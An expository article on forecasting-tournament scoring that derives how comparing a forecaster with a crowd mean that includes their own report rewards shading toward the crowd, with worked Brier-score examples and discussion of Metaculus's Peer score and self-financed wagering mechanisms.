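# Incentive distortion when a forecaster is scored against a crowd average that includes their own forecast

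## Scoring a forecaster against a crowd that includes them

Forecasting tournaments and websites collect probabilities from many people about future events, such as whether a bill will pass. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each probability into a score. Many organisers then subtract the score earned on the same question by the crowd's forecast, which is a mean or median of the individual forecasts, so a forecaster who beats the crowd finishes above zero.

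When the organiser includes a forecaster's own number in the crowd's forecast, that number affects both the forecaster's accuracy and the benchmark they have to beat. Under the standard scoring rules, honest reporting gives the highest expected score when only accuracy counts. When the number also moves the benchmark, a forecaster who disagrees with the others can usually expect a higher score by reporting a number that is not quite what they believe.

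### Beliefs, reports and proper scores

The forecaster's *belief*, p, is the probability they assign to the event given everything they know, including what they have learned from other people's forecasts. Their *report*, r, is the probability they submit. The forecaster is honest if r = p. The outcome, x, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome x, (r − x)², and lower is better. A report of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper on checking weather forecasts, introduced the score. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score but does not change which report is best.

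The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a reported probability r, it is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. A report of 80% scores about −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no minimum, so a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity.

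Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their belief, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory and list both the Brier and the log score as strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The forecaster thinks the event will happen with probability p, so the expected loss is

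p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p), the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the right probability. The other term, (r − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r = p. The penalty is only 0.0001 for a report one percentage point away from the belief, and 0.01, a hundred times as much, for a report ten points away.

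The expected log score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the honest report r = p is again the unique best one.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting site, applies it to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, about 17%, has an expected score of 0.72, while a report of 5% has an expected score of 0.80. A report of 0% would do better still, because the expected score is a straight line in r and so is highest at one end of the range.

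Properness is also easy to lose by accident, because a score built from proper scores is not necessarily proper. Adding a constant to a proper score or multiplying it by a positive number keeps it proper, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, but a nonlinear transformation may not. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public ranking of AI forecasters called ForecastBench, introduced an index based on the square root of the average Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected the post in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index reduces to the absolute error |r − x|, so a forecaster with any belief other than 50% gets the best expected score by reporting 0% or 100%. The incentive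 to misreport shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows.

### Why organisers subtract a benchmark

The term p(1 − p) makes it hard to compare forecasters who answer different questions. Even a perfectly informed forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin flip, but 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Someone who answers mostly easy questions can therefore score better than a more skilled forecaster who answers mostly hard ones. For example, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.1352, better than the 0.149 of a human crowd in one earlier study and worse than the 0.121 of a crowd in another. Because the question sets differed, these comparisons give little evidence of whether o3 is more skilled than either crowd.

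Raw average scores also give forecasters a reason to answer only some questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants to protect a good average should skip every question whose probability is too close to 50%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a perfectly informed forecaster expects a score of 0.09 on a 10% event, so a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%.

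Some adjustment for difficulty is the usual practice, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), and the adjustments range from simple standardising to elaborate statistical models. Subtracting a benchmark is among the simplest. The *relative score* is the forecaster's score minus the benchmark's, signed so that higher is better. Under the Brier score, where low numbers are good, this means taking the benchmark's loss and subtracting the forecaster's:

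relative score = (benchmark − x)² − (r − x)².

If the market probability is 60%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens, the forecaster's relative score is the market's squared error minus their own, or 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Under the log score, the relative score is the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the benchmark's probability for it.

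Now let the benchmark be some number m that the forecaster cannot affect. The one-line formula for the expected Brier loss applies to the benchmark as well as to the report, so the expected relative score is

[p(1 − p) + (m − p)²] − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] = (m − p)² − (r − p)².

The nuisance term cancels, so an intrinsically uncertain question no longer counts against whoever answers it. This leaves the squared distance between the benchmark and the forecaster's belief, minus the squared distance between the report and that belief. Questions still differ in how much a forecaster can gain, because a crowd that is nearly right leaves little room for improvement. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and the forecaster knows that the event will not happen, the most they can gain is 0.05² = 0.0025.

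Subtracting a fixed benchmark's score doesn't change the incentive to report honestly. Only (r − p)² contains the report, so the best report is r = p, and an honest forecaster's expected score is (m − p)². The incentive is also unchanged for proper scores other than the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery observe that adding a term to a proper score leaves it proper if the term depends only on the outcome. A fixed benchmark's score meets this condition because it depends on the outcome and not on the forecaster's report.

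Subtraction matters here because a ratio can reward misreporting. Meteorologists often use a *skill score*, which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

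An organiser has two ways to keep a forecaster from influencing the benchmark. The first is to take the benchmark from an outside source. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI forecasting agents by the Brier loss of a prediction market's price minus the agent's own loss, and the agents do not trade in that market. ForecastBench likewise uses the market's Brier score to measure how hard a market question was (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). The second is to use a *leave-one-out benchmark*, which compares each forecaster with the mean or median of everyone else in the crowd. For example, an older Metaculus score compares a forecaster with the median of all other predictions. Leaving the forecaster out keeps honest reporting optimal under any proper scoring rule, and it provides a baseline for measuring the distortion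 when the forecaster is included.

### Putting the report into the benchmark

The alternative is a *self-inclusive benchmark*, A, a crowd forecast that includes the scored forecaster's own report. The basketball statistics site Cleaning the Glass uses one. Its *Predict Scoring FAQ* defines the crowd prediction as the median of every user's latest prediction and compares each user with it by Brier score. The FAQ gives the Brier score's properness as one reason for choosing it. But that properness applies to (r − x)² alone, and it carries over to the difference between the forecaster's score and the crowd's only if the forecaster's report doesn't change the benchmark.

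Researchers make the same simplification. In a proof about a different flaw in tournament scoring, Sempere and Lawsen drop the aggregate's score from the calculation because it is "outside the forecaster's control". This doesn't affect their main point, which doesn't depend on the benchmark. But when the crowd forecast includes the forecaster's own, the aggregate's score is only approximately outside their control, and the approximation gets worse as the crowd gets smaller.

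For means the dependence is easy to write down. Let m now be the *others' aggregate*, the mean of everyone else's reports, and let w be the forecaster's *own weight*, the share of the crowd forecast that comes from their report. Then

A = wr + (1 − w)m.

In a simple mean of n people's forecasts, w is 1/n, which is 50% for two people and 1% for a hundred. In a weighted mean, w can be larger or smaller. The formula doesn't fit a median, because changing one report may move the median by the same amount or not at all.

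The expected relative Brier score has the same shape as before, with A in place of m:

(A − p)² − (r − p)².

This time the report r appears in both terms. The forecaster wants r to be close to p, which is the ordinary incentive to be accurate. They also want A to be far from p, because they expect a benchmark far from their belief to score worse. Since A already lies on the others' side of p, moving r toward the others pushes A further from p. *Shading* means reporting a probability moved from one's belief toward the others' aggregate.

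Shading can look like learning from the crowd, but it is different because p already includes everything the forecaster has learned from the others' numbers. A forecaster who lowers their belief from 80% to 70% after seeing well-informed people at 40% has learned from the crowd. If they then submit 60% while still believing 70%, they are shading.

### Two people, 70% against 40%

The smallest possible crowd has two forecasters. One believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the other has reported 40%. The benchmark is the mean of the two reports, so w = ½ and m = 0.4.

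If the forecaster reports 70%, the benchmark is 55% and their expected relative score is (0.55 − 0.70)² − 0 = 0.0225. If they dishonestly report 60% instead, the benchmark drops to 50% and their expected relative score rises by a third, to (0.50 − 0.70)² − (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.0300.

Calculating the expected scores directly from the two outcomes confirms this. With the honest report, the forecaster gets 0.45² − 0.30² = 0.1125 if the event happens and 0.55² − 0.70² = −0.1875 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.1125 − 0.3 × 0.1875 = 0.0225. With the shaded report, the forecaster gets 0.09 or −0.11, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.0300.

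The table sets a range of reports against both kinds of benchmark.

| Report | Expected score against the other person alone (40%) | Mean of the two reports | Expected score against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0500 | 45% | 0.0225 |
| 60% | 0.0800 | 50% | 0.0300 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.0900 | 55% | 0.0225 |
| 80% | 0.0800 | 60% | 0 |

A forecaster scored against the other person alone does best by reporting their true belief. When they are scored against the mean, their best report is 60%, which matches the general formula. A report of 50%, twenty points from their belief, does as well as reporting the belief itself.

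By the forecaster's own beliefs, their report has become less accurate, with its expected Brier loss rising from 0.21 to 0.22. But the benchmark's expected loss has risen more, from 0.2325 to 0.25, and the score depends only on the difference between the two losses.

The forecaster gains most from the first small step away from an honest report. Moving the report from 70% to 69% adds 0.0001 to the forecaster's own expected loss and about 0.0015 to the benchmark's, about fifteen times as much. With each further step, the amount added to the forecaster's loss grows faster than the amount added to the benchmark's, and by 60% the two amounts are equal.

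### What the calculation assumes

The forecaster in the example maximises their expected score, not their chance of winning. When only the top few places earn a prize, forecasters have a reason to misreport under any benchmark, because an unusual forecast gives them a better chance of standing out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect predictor in a five-question tournament against 30 others. The predictor finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly, and 16.2% of the time when it distorted its forecast on a single question. Such contests combine this incentive with the one the benchmark creates, so the benchmark's effect is easier to study without prizes.

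The example also holds the other person's report fixed at 40%. In practice, that person may also shade their report or react to what they see, and then m is no longer fixed.

Finally, the calculation treats one question at a time. This is valid if the forecaster's total is a plain sum of relative scores and a report on one question has no effect on the others, because maximising the expected score on each question then maximises the expected sum. These three assumptions apply until stated otherwise.

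## The average of the scores and the score of the average

An organiser can compare a forecaster with a crowd by averaging everyone's reports and scoring the result, as in the example with reports of 70% and 40%, or by scoring each person separately and averaging the scores. Either benchmark can include the forecaster's own report, but only the score of the average report gives the forecaster a reason to misreport.

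The two benchmarks also differ in value. In the example, if the event happens, the two Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.225, while the mean report of 55% has a loss of 0.2025. If the event does not happen, the mean loss is 0.325 and the mean report's loss is 0.3025. The mean report does better by 0.0225 in both cases, so it is the harder benchmark to beat.

### Why including oneself in the mean score is harmless

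Let S(r) be the forecaster's score for the report r, signed so that higher is better. For the Brier score, this is minus the squared error. If the forecaster's own weight is w, the mean score of the whole crowd is wS(r) + (1 − w) × (others' mean score). The forecaster's relative score is therefore

S(r) − [wS(r) + (1 − w) × (others' mean score)] = (1 − w) × [S(r) − others' mean score].

The expression in the last pair of brackets is a proper score minus a benchmark that the forecaster cannot affect, so its expected value is highest when r = p. Multiplying it by the positive number 1 − w makes the relative score smaller but doesn't change which report is best.

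The shrinkage is large only in small crowds. A forecaster whose score is 0.09 better than the others' mean gets a relative score of 0.045 in a crowd of two, 0.081 in a crowd of ten and 0.0891 in a crowd of a hundred. In the two-person example, the honest report of 70% has an expected relative score of 0.045 when compared with the mean score, and the shaded report of 60% has 0.040. The shaded report was the better choice when the comparison was with the score of the mean report.

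We can also treat the relative score as an average of comparisons between the forecaster and each member of the crowd. Including the forecaster in the crowd adds a comparison with themselves, which is always zero.

### Payments that add up to zero

Designers of forecasting contests have used the mean of the scores for over twenty years, mainly because it lets a group fund its own prizes. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) designed payments to induce several forecasters to tell the truth while rewarding the better ones. In its simplest form, their rule pays each forecaster their own proper score minus the mean score of everyone else, a leave-one-out benchmark. The payments add up to zero because each is an average of pairwise score differences, and every difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Kilgour and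 Gerchak also allow the organiser to add a subsidy fixed in advance, and they suggest using the rule for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget.

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to people who stake different amounts of money. Their *weighted-score mechanism* puts all the stakes into a pot and divides the pot once the outcome is known. If a bettor stakes b, their payout is

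b × [1 + s(r) − (the mean of everyone's s, weighted by stake)],

where s is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − x)². The limits on s mean that nobody can lose more than their stake. The weighted mean includes the bettor's own score, so this is a self-inclusive version of the mean of the scores.

Suppose one person stakes $30 on a report of 70% and another stakes $10 on a report of 40%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.91 and 0.64, and the mean weighted by stake is 0.8425. The first person receives 30 × 1.0675 = $32.025 and the second receives 10 × 0.7975 = $7.975, which add up to the $40 pot.

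The proof that honesty is best follows the algebra above. When Lambert and colleagues collect the terms that contain the bettor's own report, they get the expected value of s(r) multiplied by the stake and by

1 − b/B,

where B is the total staked. Since b/B is the bettor's own weight, this is the factor 1 − w again. In the example it is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. A first bettor who believes 70% expects a profit of 30 × 0.25 × 0.09 = $0.675 from an honest report and $0.60 from a report of 60%.

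With equal stakes, the factor becomes (n − 1)/n, and Lambert and colleagues remark that the payouts are then proportional to those of Kilgour and Gerchak. They keep the factor because it protects the mechanism against people who open several accounts. Suppose one forecaster expects to outscore two rivals by 0.03. Under the Kilgour–Gerchak rule, one account has an expected payment of 0.03. If the forecaster opens a second account and submits the same report, each account has the other in its benchmark, so the expected payment per account falls to 0.02, but the total rises to 0.04. In the weighted-score mechanism, with a stake of $1 each, a single account has an expected profit of $0.02. Splitting the dollar between two accounts gives $0.01 on each, so the forecaster gains nothing from the second account. Lambert and colleagues therefore include the bettor in the benchmark deliberately, and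 this does not weaken the incentive to be honest. They note, however, that Johnstone's market-style extension to unequal stakes, *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, is not truthful.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), a later version of the work, rewrites the Brier payout as a set of transfers between pairs of bettors. In each pair, the bettor with the larger loss pays the other an amount proportional to the difference between their losses.

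In the 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues also identify a case in which the proof fails. The proof treats 1 − w as a fixed number, but people may stake more money when they have evidence that the event will happen. The total staked and 1 − w are then both correlated with the outcome. They find that this can slightly bias reports away from the truth, and that the bias disappears as each person's share of the money approaches zero.

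The same thing can happen in a contest without money if the size of the crowd depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster with a belief of 50% expects ten participants if the event will happen and twenty if it will not. The factor 1 − w is 0.9 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so the score penalizes errors slightly more when the event does not happen. The best report under the Brier score is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.475), or about 48.6%, which is a small distortion for such a large difference in turnout.

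### Metaculus's Peer score

Metaculus has used a mean-of-scores benchmark since November 2023. Its *Peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of all other forecasters on the question, multiplied by 100. The Metaculus FAQ gives an example with log scores of −1, 1 and 2, which are possible on questions with a continuous range of answers. The three Peer scores, before multiplication by 100, are −2.5, 0.5 and 2, which add up to zero.

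If each forecaster's own score were included in their benchmark, everyone would be compared with the same mean score of 2/3, and the relative scores would be −5/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Each of these is two thirds of the corresponding Peer score, because (n − 1)/n is 2/3 for three people. In a note on measuring disagreement, the AI forecasting company Mantic includes the forecaster being scored in the average when it defines the Peer score. Its formula gives different numbers from Metaculus's, partly because it also uses base-2 logarithms, but the best report is the same.

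The Peer score can also look like a comparison with a crowd forecast. The average of several logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so, as the FAQ notes,

Peer score = 100 × [ln(forecaster's probability) − ln(geometric mean of the others' probabilities)],

where every probability is the one given to the outcome that happened. The geometric mean of N numbers is the Nth root of their product. However, this benchmark is generally not a real forecast, because its probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to less than 100% unless all the others agree.

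For example, if two other forecasters report 40% and 90%, the geometric mean is 60% for "yes" and about 24.5% for "no", which add up to 84.5%. Dividing both numbers by 0.845 makes them sum to 100% and gives a forecast of about 71% for "yes". A forecaster who submits 71% gets a Peer score of about +17 whether or not the event happens, because the benchmark's two probabilities sum to less than 100%.

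Including the forecaster in the geometric mean is harmless as long as the mean is not rescaled to total 100%. Rescaling would turn the benchmark into the score of a crowd forecast, but it would also raise the benchmark. When the reports are closer together, the total before rescaling is closer to 100%, so rescaling raises the benchmark less. The forecaster could then weaken the benchmark by moving their report toward the others'.

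The Peer score is proper on each question, but this does not guarantee an incentive to forecast honestly across a whole tournament. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament participants by the weighted sum of their Peer scores and divided prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. Participants with negative totals receive nothing. Squaring rewards variable totals as well as high ones. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

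Metaculus introduced the Peer score to replace the Relative score, its older median-based score. Sylvain (2023) explained the change on the site in *Scores and medals*. Most forecasters had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction, the site's crowd forecast, was hard to beat. Metaculus said this demoralised many people and discouraged them from entering tournaments. Peer scores, by contrast, average zero. The site also wanted scores that did not depend on the Community Prediction, because it had considered improving how it combined forecasts but disliked how this would affect Relative scores.

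Metaculus wanted a score independent of the Community Prediction so that it could change its aggregation method. A score built this way also avoids any incentive to influence a crowd forecast, but Metaculus did not list self-inclusion among its reasons. Its formula for the Relative score already left the forecaster out of the median, although the essay describes that score as a comparison with the Community Prediction. The essay credits Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

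### The spread of the reports

Under the Brier score, a simple identity connects the two benchmarks. As before, A is the mean of all the reports. For each report rᵢ, write the error rᵢ − x as (rᵢ − A) + (A − x), and square it:

(rᵢ − x)² = (rᵢ − A)² + 2(rᵢ − A)(A − x) + (A − x)².

Now average over the crowd. The differences rᵢ − A average to zero, so the middle term disappears, leaving

(A − x)² = mean of (rᵢ − x)² − mean of (rᵢ − A)².

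The loss of the mean report equals the mean loss minus the *spread*, the average squared distance of the reports from their mean. Reports of 70% and 40% are each 15 points from their mean, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is the gap between the two benchmarks at the start of the section. The gap is the same for both outcomes because the spread doesn't depend on x. The identity also holds for weighted means if every average uses the same weights.

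The spread explains why so many people look bad when they are scored against the average report. Relative scores average zero if the benchmark is the mean of the scores, but if it is the score of the mean report, they average minus the spread, which is negative whenever anyone disagrees. In the example, if the event happens, the person at 70% gets 0.1125 and the person at 40% gets −0.1575, for an average of −0.0225. Metaculus's Relative score used a median and the log score, so this formula does not apply to it, but its users complained of a similar effect.

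Confusing the two benchmarks can also lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. Sempere and Lawsen first define the "relative Brier score" as the difference between a forecaster's score and the aggregate's. In a later theorem, they use the same name for the difference from the average score of all other forecasters, and they conclude that someone who knows nothing about a question should submit the others' mean report instead of skipping it. This is correct for the average of the scores, where by the identity the forecaster gains the others' spread. If the others report 40% and 90%, a forecaster who copies their mean of 65% gains 0.0625 whether or not the event happens. But if the benchmark is the score of the others' mean report, copying that report always gains zero.

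The identity also isolates the cause of the distortion. A forecaster whose benchmark is the score of the whole crowd's mean report has a relative score of

(1 − w) × [S(r) − others' mean score] − spread.

The first part is the harmless, shrunken score, which is best when the forecaster is honest. The spread is a penalty for disagreement that does not depend on the outcome, and the forecaster can reduce it by moving toward the others. In the two-person example, subtracting the spread from the first part gives the same expected scores as before:

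| Report | Expected score against the mean of the two scores | Spread | Expected score against the mean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 60% | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.0450 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |

The incentive to misreport comes entirely from the forecaster's influence on the spread. A leave-one-out benchmark also has a spread, but that spread gives the forecaster no reason to misreport because it depends only on the others' reports.

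To measure that influence, let m again be the others' mean report. The forecaster is (1 − w)(r − m) away from the crowd mean, and the others' mean is w(r − m) away from it on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by w and 1 − w gives

spread = w(1 − w)(r − m)² + (1 − w) × (the others' own spread).

Only w(1 − w)(r − m)² depends on the forecaster's report. If the report is 30 points from the others' mean, this part of the penalty is 0.0225 in a crowd of two, 0.0081 in a crowd of ten and about 0.0009 in a crowd of a hundred.

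## The direction and size of the best misreport under the Brier score

When the benchmark is the score of the crowd's mean report, moving toward the others reduces a forecaster's penalty for disagreement but also makes their report less accurate. Under the Brier score, in a crowd of n people with equal weights, the best report lies 1/(n + 1) of the way from the forecaster's belief to the others' mean.

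The size of this move is specific to the Brier score. But under the log score and other smooth strictly proper scores, a small step toward the other forecasters' reports also raises the expected relative score, provided that the crowd forecast responds smoothly to each report.

### Why a small step toward the others pays

The argument rests on three facts about a forecaster who is currently reporting their belief.

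1. *Their own expected score is flat.* A strictly proper score peaks at r = p, and a smooth curve is level at its peak. Under the Brier score, moving the report by a tenth of a percentage point costs only 0.000001 in expectation.
2. *The benchmark's expected score is not flat, unless the crowd already agrees with the forecaster.* If the belief is 70%, moving the benchmark from 55% to 54% adds 0.0031 to its expected loss.
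3. *The benchmark moves with the report.* If the crowd forecast is a mean, it moves by w for each unit change in the report.

A small step toward the others' forecasts therefore adds to both the forecaster's loss and the benchmark's. Halving the step divides the forecaster's extra loss by four but the benchmark's by only about two, so a small enough step always adds more to the benchmark's loss.

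This is true even in a large crowd. Suppose the forecaster is one of a hundred people and believes the probability is 70%, while the others' forecasts average 40%. Lowering the report from 70% by 0.1 percentage points lowers the benchmark by only 0.001 percentage points. That still adds about 0.000006 to the benchmark's expected loss, about six times what it adds to the forecaster's.

To see why the same direction holds for other scores, suppose a forecast of q earns s₁(q) if the event happens and s₀(q) if it does not, with higher scores better. For a forecaster with belief p, the slope of the expected score is p s₁′(q) + (1 − p) s₀′(q), where the primes denote slopes. Properness requires this slope to be zero when q = p, whatever the belief is. That is possible only if s₁′(q) = (1 − q)k(q) and s₀′(q) = −q k(q) for some function k, and the slope then simplifies to

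(p − q) × k(q).

The function k measures how heavily the score penalizes small errors near q. It equals 2 for the Brier score and 1/[q(1 − q)] for the log score, so it is positive for both.

At the honest report, the forecaster's own slope is zero, which leaves only the benchmark's part of the relative score:

slope of the expected relative score = (A − p) × k(A) × (change in A per unit change in r).

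If the others' mean is below the forecaster's belief, then A is below it too and the slope is negative, so the expected relative score rises as the report falls. If the others' mean is above the belief, the slope is positive and the expected score rises with the report. The slope is zero if A = p, so a forecaster who agrees with the crowd has no reason to misreport.

The argument requires that the crowd forecast always change when the forecaster's report changes. A median does not always change, and the best misreport can then even be to move away from the other forecasts.

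The direction of the misreport also depends on the forecaster wanting the crowd forecast to do badly. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, studied the opposite incentive, a reward for the accuracy of a crowd average that includes the forecaster's own report. A forecaster with that reward wants A to equal p, so their best report is m + (p − m)/w, or as close to it as the scale allows. If they believe 70% and one other person reports 40%, they should report 100%, which makes the mean 70%.

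Peker proposed the reward to correct a known flaw in averages. When everyone has seen some of the same evidence, each person's forecast reflects it, and the average gives it too much weight. A forecaster who also has private evidence can correct the average by exaggerating in the direction of that evidence.

In an online experiment, Peker asked people to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone saw ten sample flips, and participants assigned to be experts each saw ten more private flips. One study placed each human in a crowd with 4, 9 or 29 computer agents that used only the shared flips. On average, the experts exaggerated toward their private evidence when their reward depended on the crowd's accuracy. People can therefore notice and act on their own influence on an average, at least when an experiment makes it obvious. The incentive in a tournament is harder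 to see and usually much weaker.

### The best report and what it gains

If the crowd forecast is a mean, the exact size of the best misreport takes a few lines to derive. The forecaster wants to maximise

(A − p)² − (r − p)², where A = wr + (1 − w)m.

Because A changes by w for each unit of r, the slope of this expression is 2w(A − p) − 2(r − p). It is zero when

r − p = w(A − p).

At the best report, then, the distance from the belief to the report is w times the distance from the belief to the benchmark. Substituting the formula for A and solving for r gives

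best report = (p + wm)/(1 + w).

This is a maximum because the slope falls by a constant 2(1 − w²) per unit of r. The best report is an average of the forecaster's belief and the others' mean, weighted 1 to w. Since w is less than 1, it is never more than halfway from the belief to the others' mean.

With equal weights, w = 1/n and the shift is

best report − p = (m − p)/(n + 1).

A forecaster in a crowd of two should shift their report a third of the way from their own belief to the other person's forecast, and one in a crowd of ten should shift it an eleventh of the way to the others' mean. For a given crowd size, the shift depends only on the gap between m and p. A forecaster at 35% facing a mean of 5% should therefore shift by the same number of points as one at 70% facing a mean of 40%. Under the log score, the shift depends on more than the gap.

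The gain follows by substitution. At the best report, the benchmark is (m − p)/(1 + w) away from the belief and the report is w(m − p)/(1 + w) away from it. Squaring both distances and subtracting gives an expected relative score of (p − m)²(1 − w)/(1 + w). An honest forecaster expects (1 − w)²(p − m)². The difference is

gain = (1 − w)w²(p − m)²/(1 + w).

The table applies these formulas to a forecaster who believes 70% when the others' mean is 40%.

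| People in the crowd | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score at the best report | Gain | Gain as a share of the honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 33% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.0576 | 0.0600 | 0.0024 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 0.0729 | 0.0736 | 0.00074 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.088209 | 0.088218 | 0.0000088 | 0.01% |

The shift shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the gain in proportion to 1/n². Going from ten people to a hundred cuts the shift by a factor of about 9 and the gain by a factor of about 83. The gain shrinks faster because, in a larger crowd, the forecaster shifts less and each point of that shift has less effect on the benchmark.

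The last column doesn't depend on p or m, because dividing the gain by the honest score gives w²/(1 − w²), which is 1/(n² − 1) with equal weights. A forecaster who disagrees strongly with the crowd gains more points from shading than one who disagrees slightly, but the percentage gain is the same.

The organiser gets a less accurate individual report. The misreport raises the forecaster's own expected Brier loss by the square of the shift, which is 0.01 in the crowd of two and 0.00074 in the crowd of ten. The forecaster's gain in relative score is 1 − w² times this increase, so the two are almost equal in all but the smallest crowds.

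A forecaster who has to guess the others' mean may shade their report by the wrong amount. The expected relative score is a parabola in r, so missing the best report by a distance d in either direction worsens it by (1 − w²)d². A shift in the right direction therefore beats honest reporting if it is less than twice the best shift, and does worse if it is more. In the crowd of ten, every report between 64.5% and 70% is better than 70%. If the forecaster thinks the others' mean is 30% when it is really 60%, they will lower their report by 3.6 points. The best reduction is only 0.9 points, so they would have scored better by reporting 70%.

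### Why a wild report fails

A forecaster who benefits from a worse benchmark can use their own report to worsen it. For example, someone who believes the probability is 70% could report 0%, which would lower the crowd forecast as far as a single report can.

Changing the report moves the benchmark by only a fraction w of the change. In the crowd of ten, a report of 0% lowers the benchmark from 43% to 36%, but it is 70 points below the forecaster's belief. Their expected relative score falls from 0.0729 to −0.3744. Even in the crowd of two, where the forecaster has half the weight, a report of 0% has an expected relative score of −0.24.

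Whatever the crowd size, the forecaster's best report never goes past the others' mean. If a report did, the crowd forecast would lie between the report and that mean, so it would be closer to the forecaster's belief than the report is, and the forecaster would expect to score worse than the benchmark. Copying the others' mean would be better, because it gives a relative score of zero.

Sabotage becomes profitable if a different account takes the loss. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who uses puppet accounts to submit bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. In the two-person example, a puppet account at 0% lowers the mean of all the reports from 55% to about 37%. The main account can stay at 70%, and its expected score rises from 0.0225 to 0.1111. The puppet's expected score is −0.379, but that doesn't deter the forecaster if she can abandon the account.

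Sempere and Lawsen point out that the puppet also helps everyone else who answered those questions, so the trick works best on questions that few rivals have answered. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the puppet raises the expected score of the person at 40% from −0.0675 to 0.0211. A leave-one-out benchmark doesn't help the organiser, because the puppet counts as one of the others. With that benchmark, the puppet would raise the main account's expected score from 0.09 to 0.25. Puppet accounts are a problem for identity checks, and they arise whether or not the benchmark includes the scored forecaster.

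### The hidden fine for disagreement

The relative score against a self-inclusive mean has an exact connection to the leave-one-out relative score. Think of the crowd as having two members, the forecaster with weight w and the others' mean report with weight 1 − w. The mean is A, and the spread of this two-member crowd is w(1 − w)(r − m)². The identity for the loss of a mean report then gives

(A − x)² = w(r − x)² + (1 − w)(m − x)² − w(1 − w)(r − m)².

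Subtracting the forecaster's own loss, (r − x)², from both sides leaves

relative score = (1 − w) × [leave-one-out relative score − w(r − m)²].

The penalty for disagreement is now w(r − m)², which is subtracted from the leave-one-out relative score, (m − x)² − (r − x)².

In the two-person example, an honest forecaster who believes 70% receives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. Their leave-one-out score is 0.27 if the event happens and −0.33 if it does not. Subtracting the penalty from each score and halving the result gives 0.1125 and −0.1875, as in the direct calculation.

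The identity also gives a shorter way to find the best report. Ignoring terms they cannot affect, the forecaster wants to minimise (r − p)² + w(r − m)². The minimum is at r = (p + wm)/(1 + w), the weighted average of their belief p, with weight 1, and the others' mean m, with weight w.

Machine learning researchers call the underlying identity the *ambiguity decomposition* and use it to explain why averaging several models works. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby and write it out for yes-or-no forecasts with equal weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a short proof for unequal weights, which is the form needed here. The spread among predictions helps these researchers, but it counts against forecasters whose benchmark is the mean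 report.

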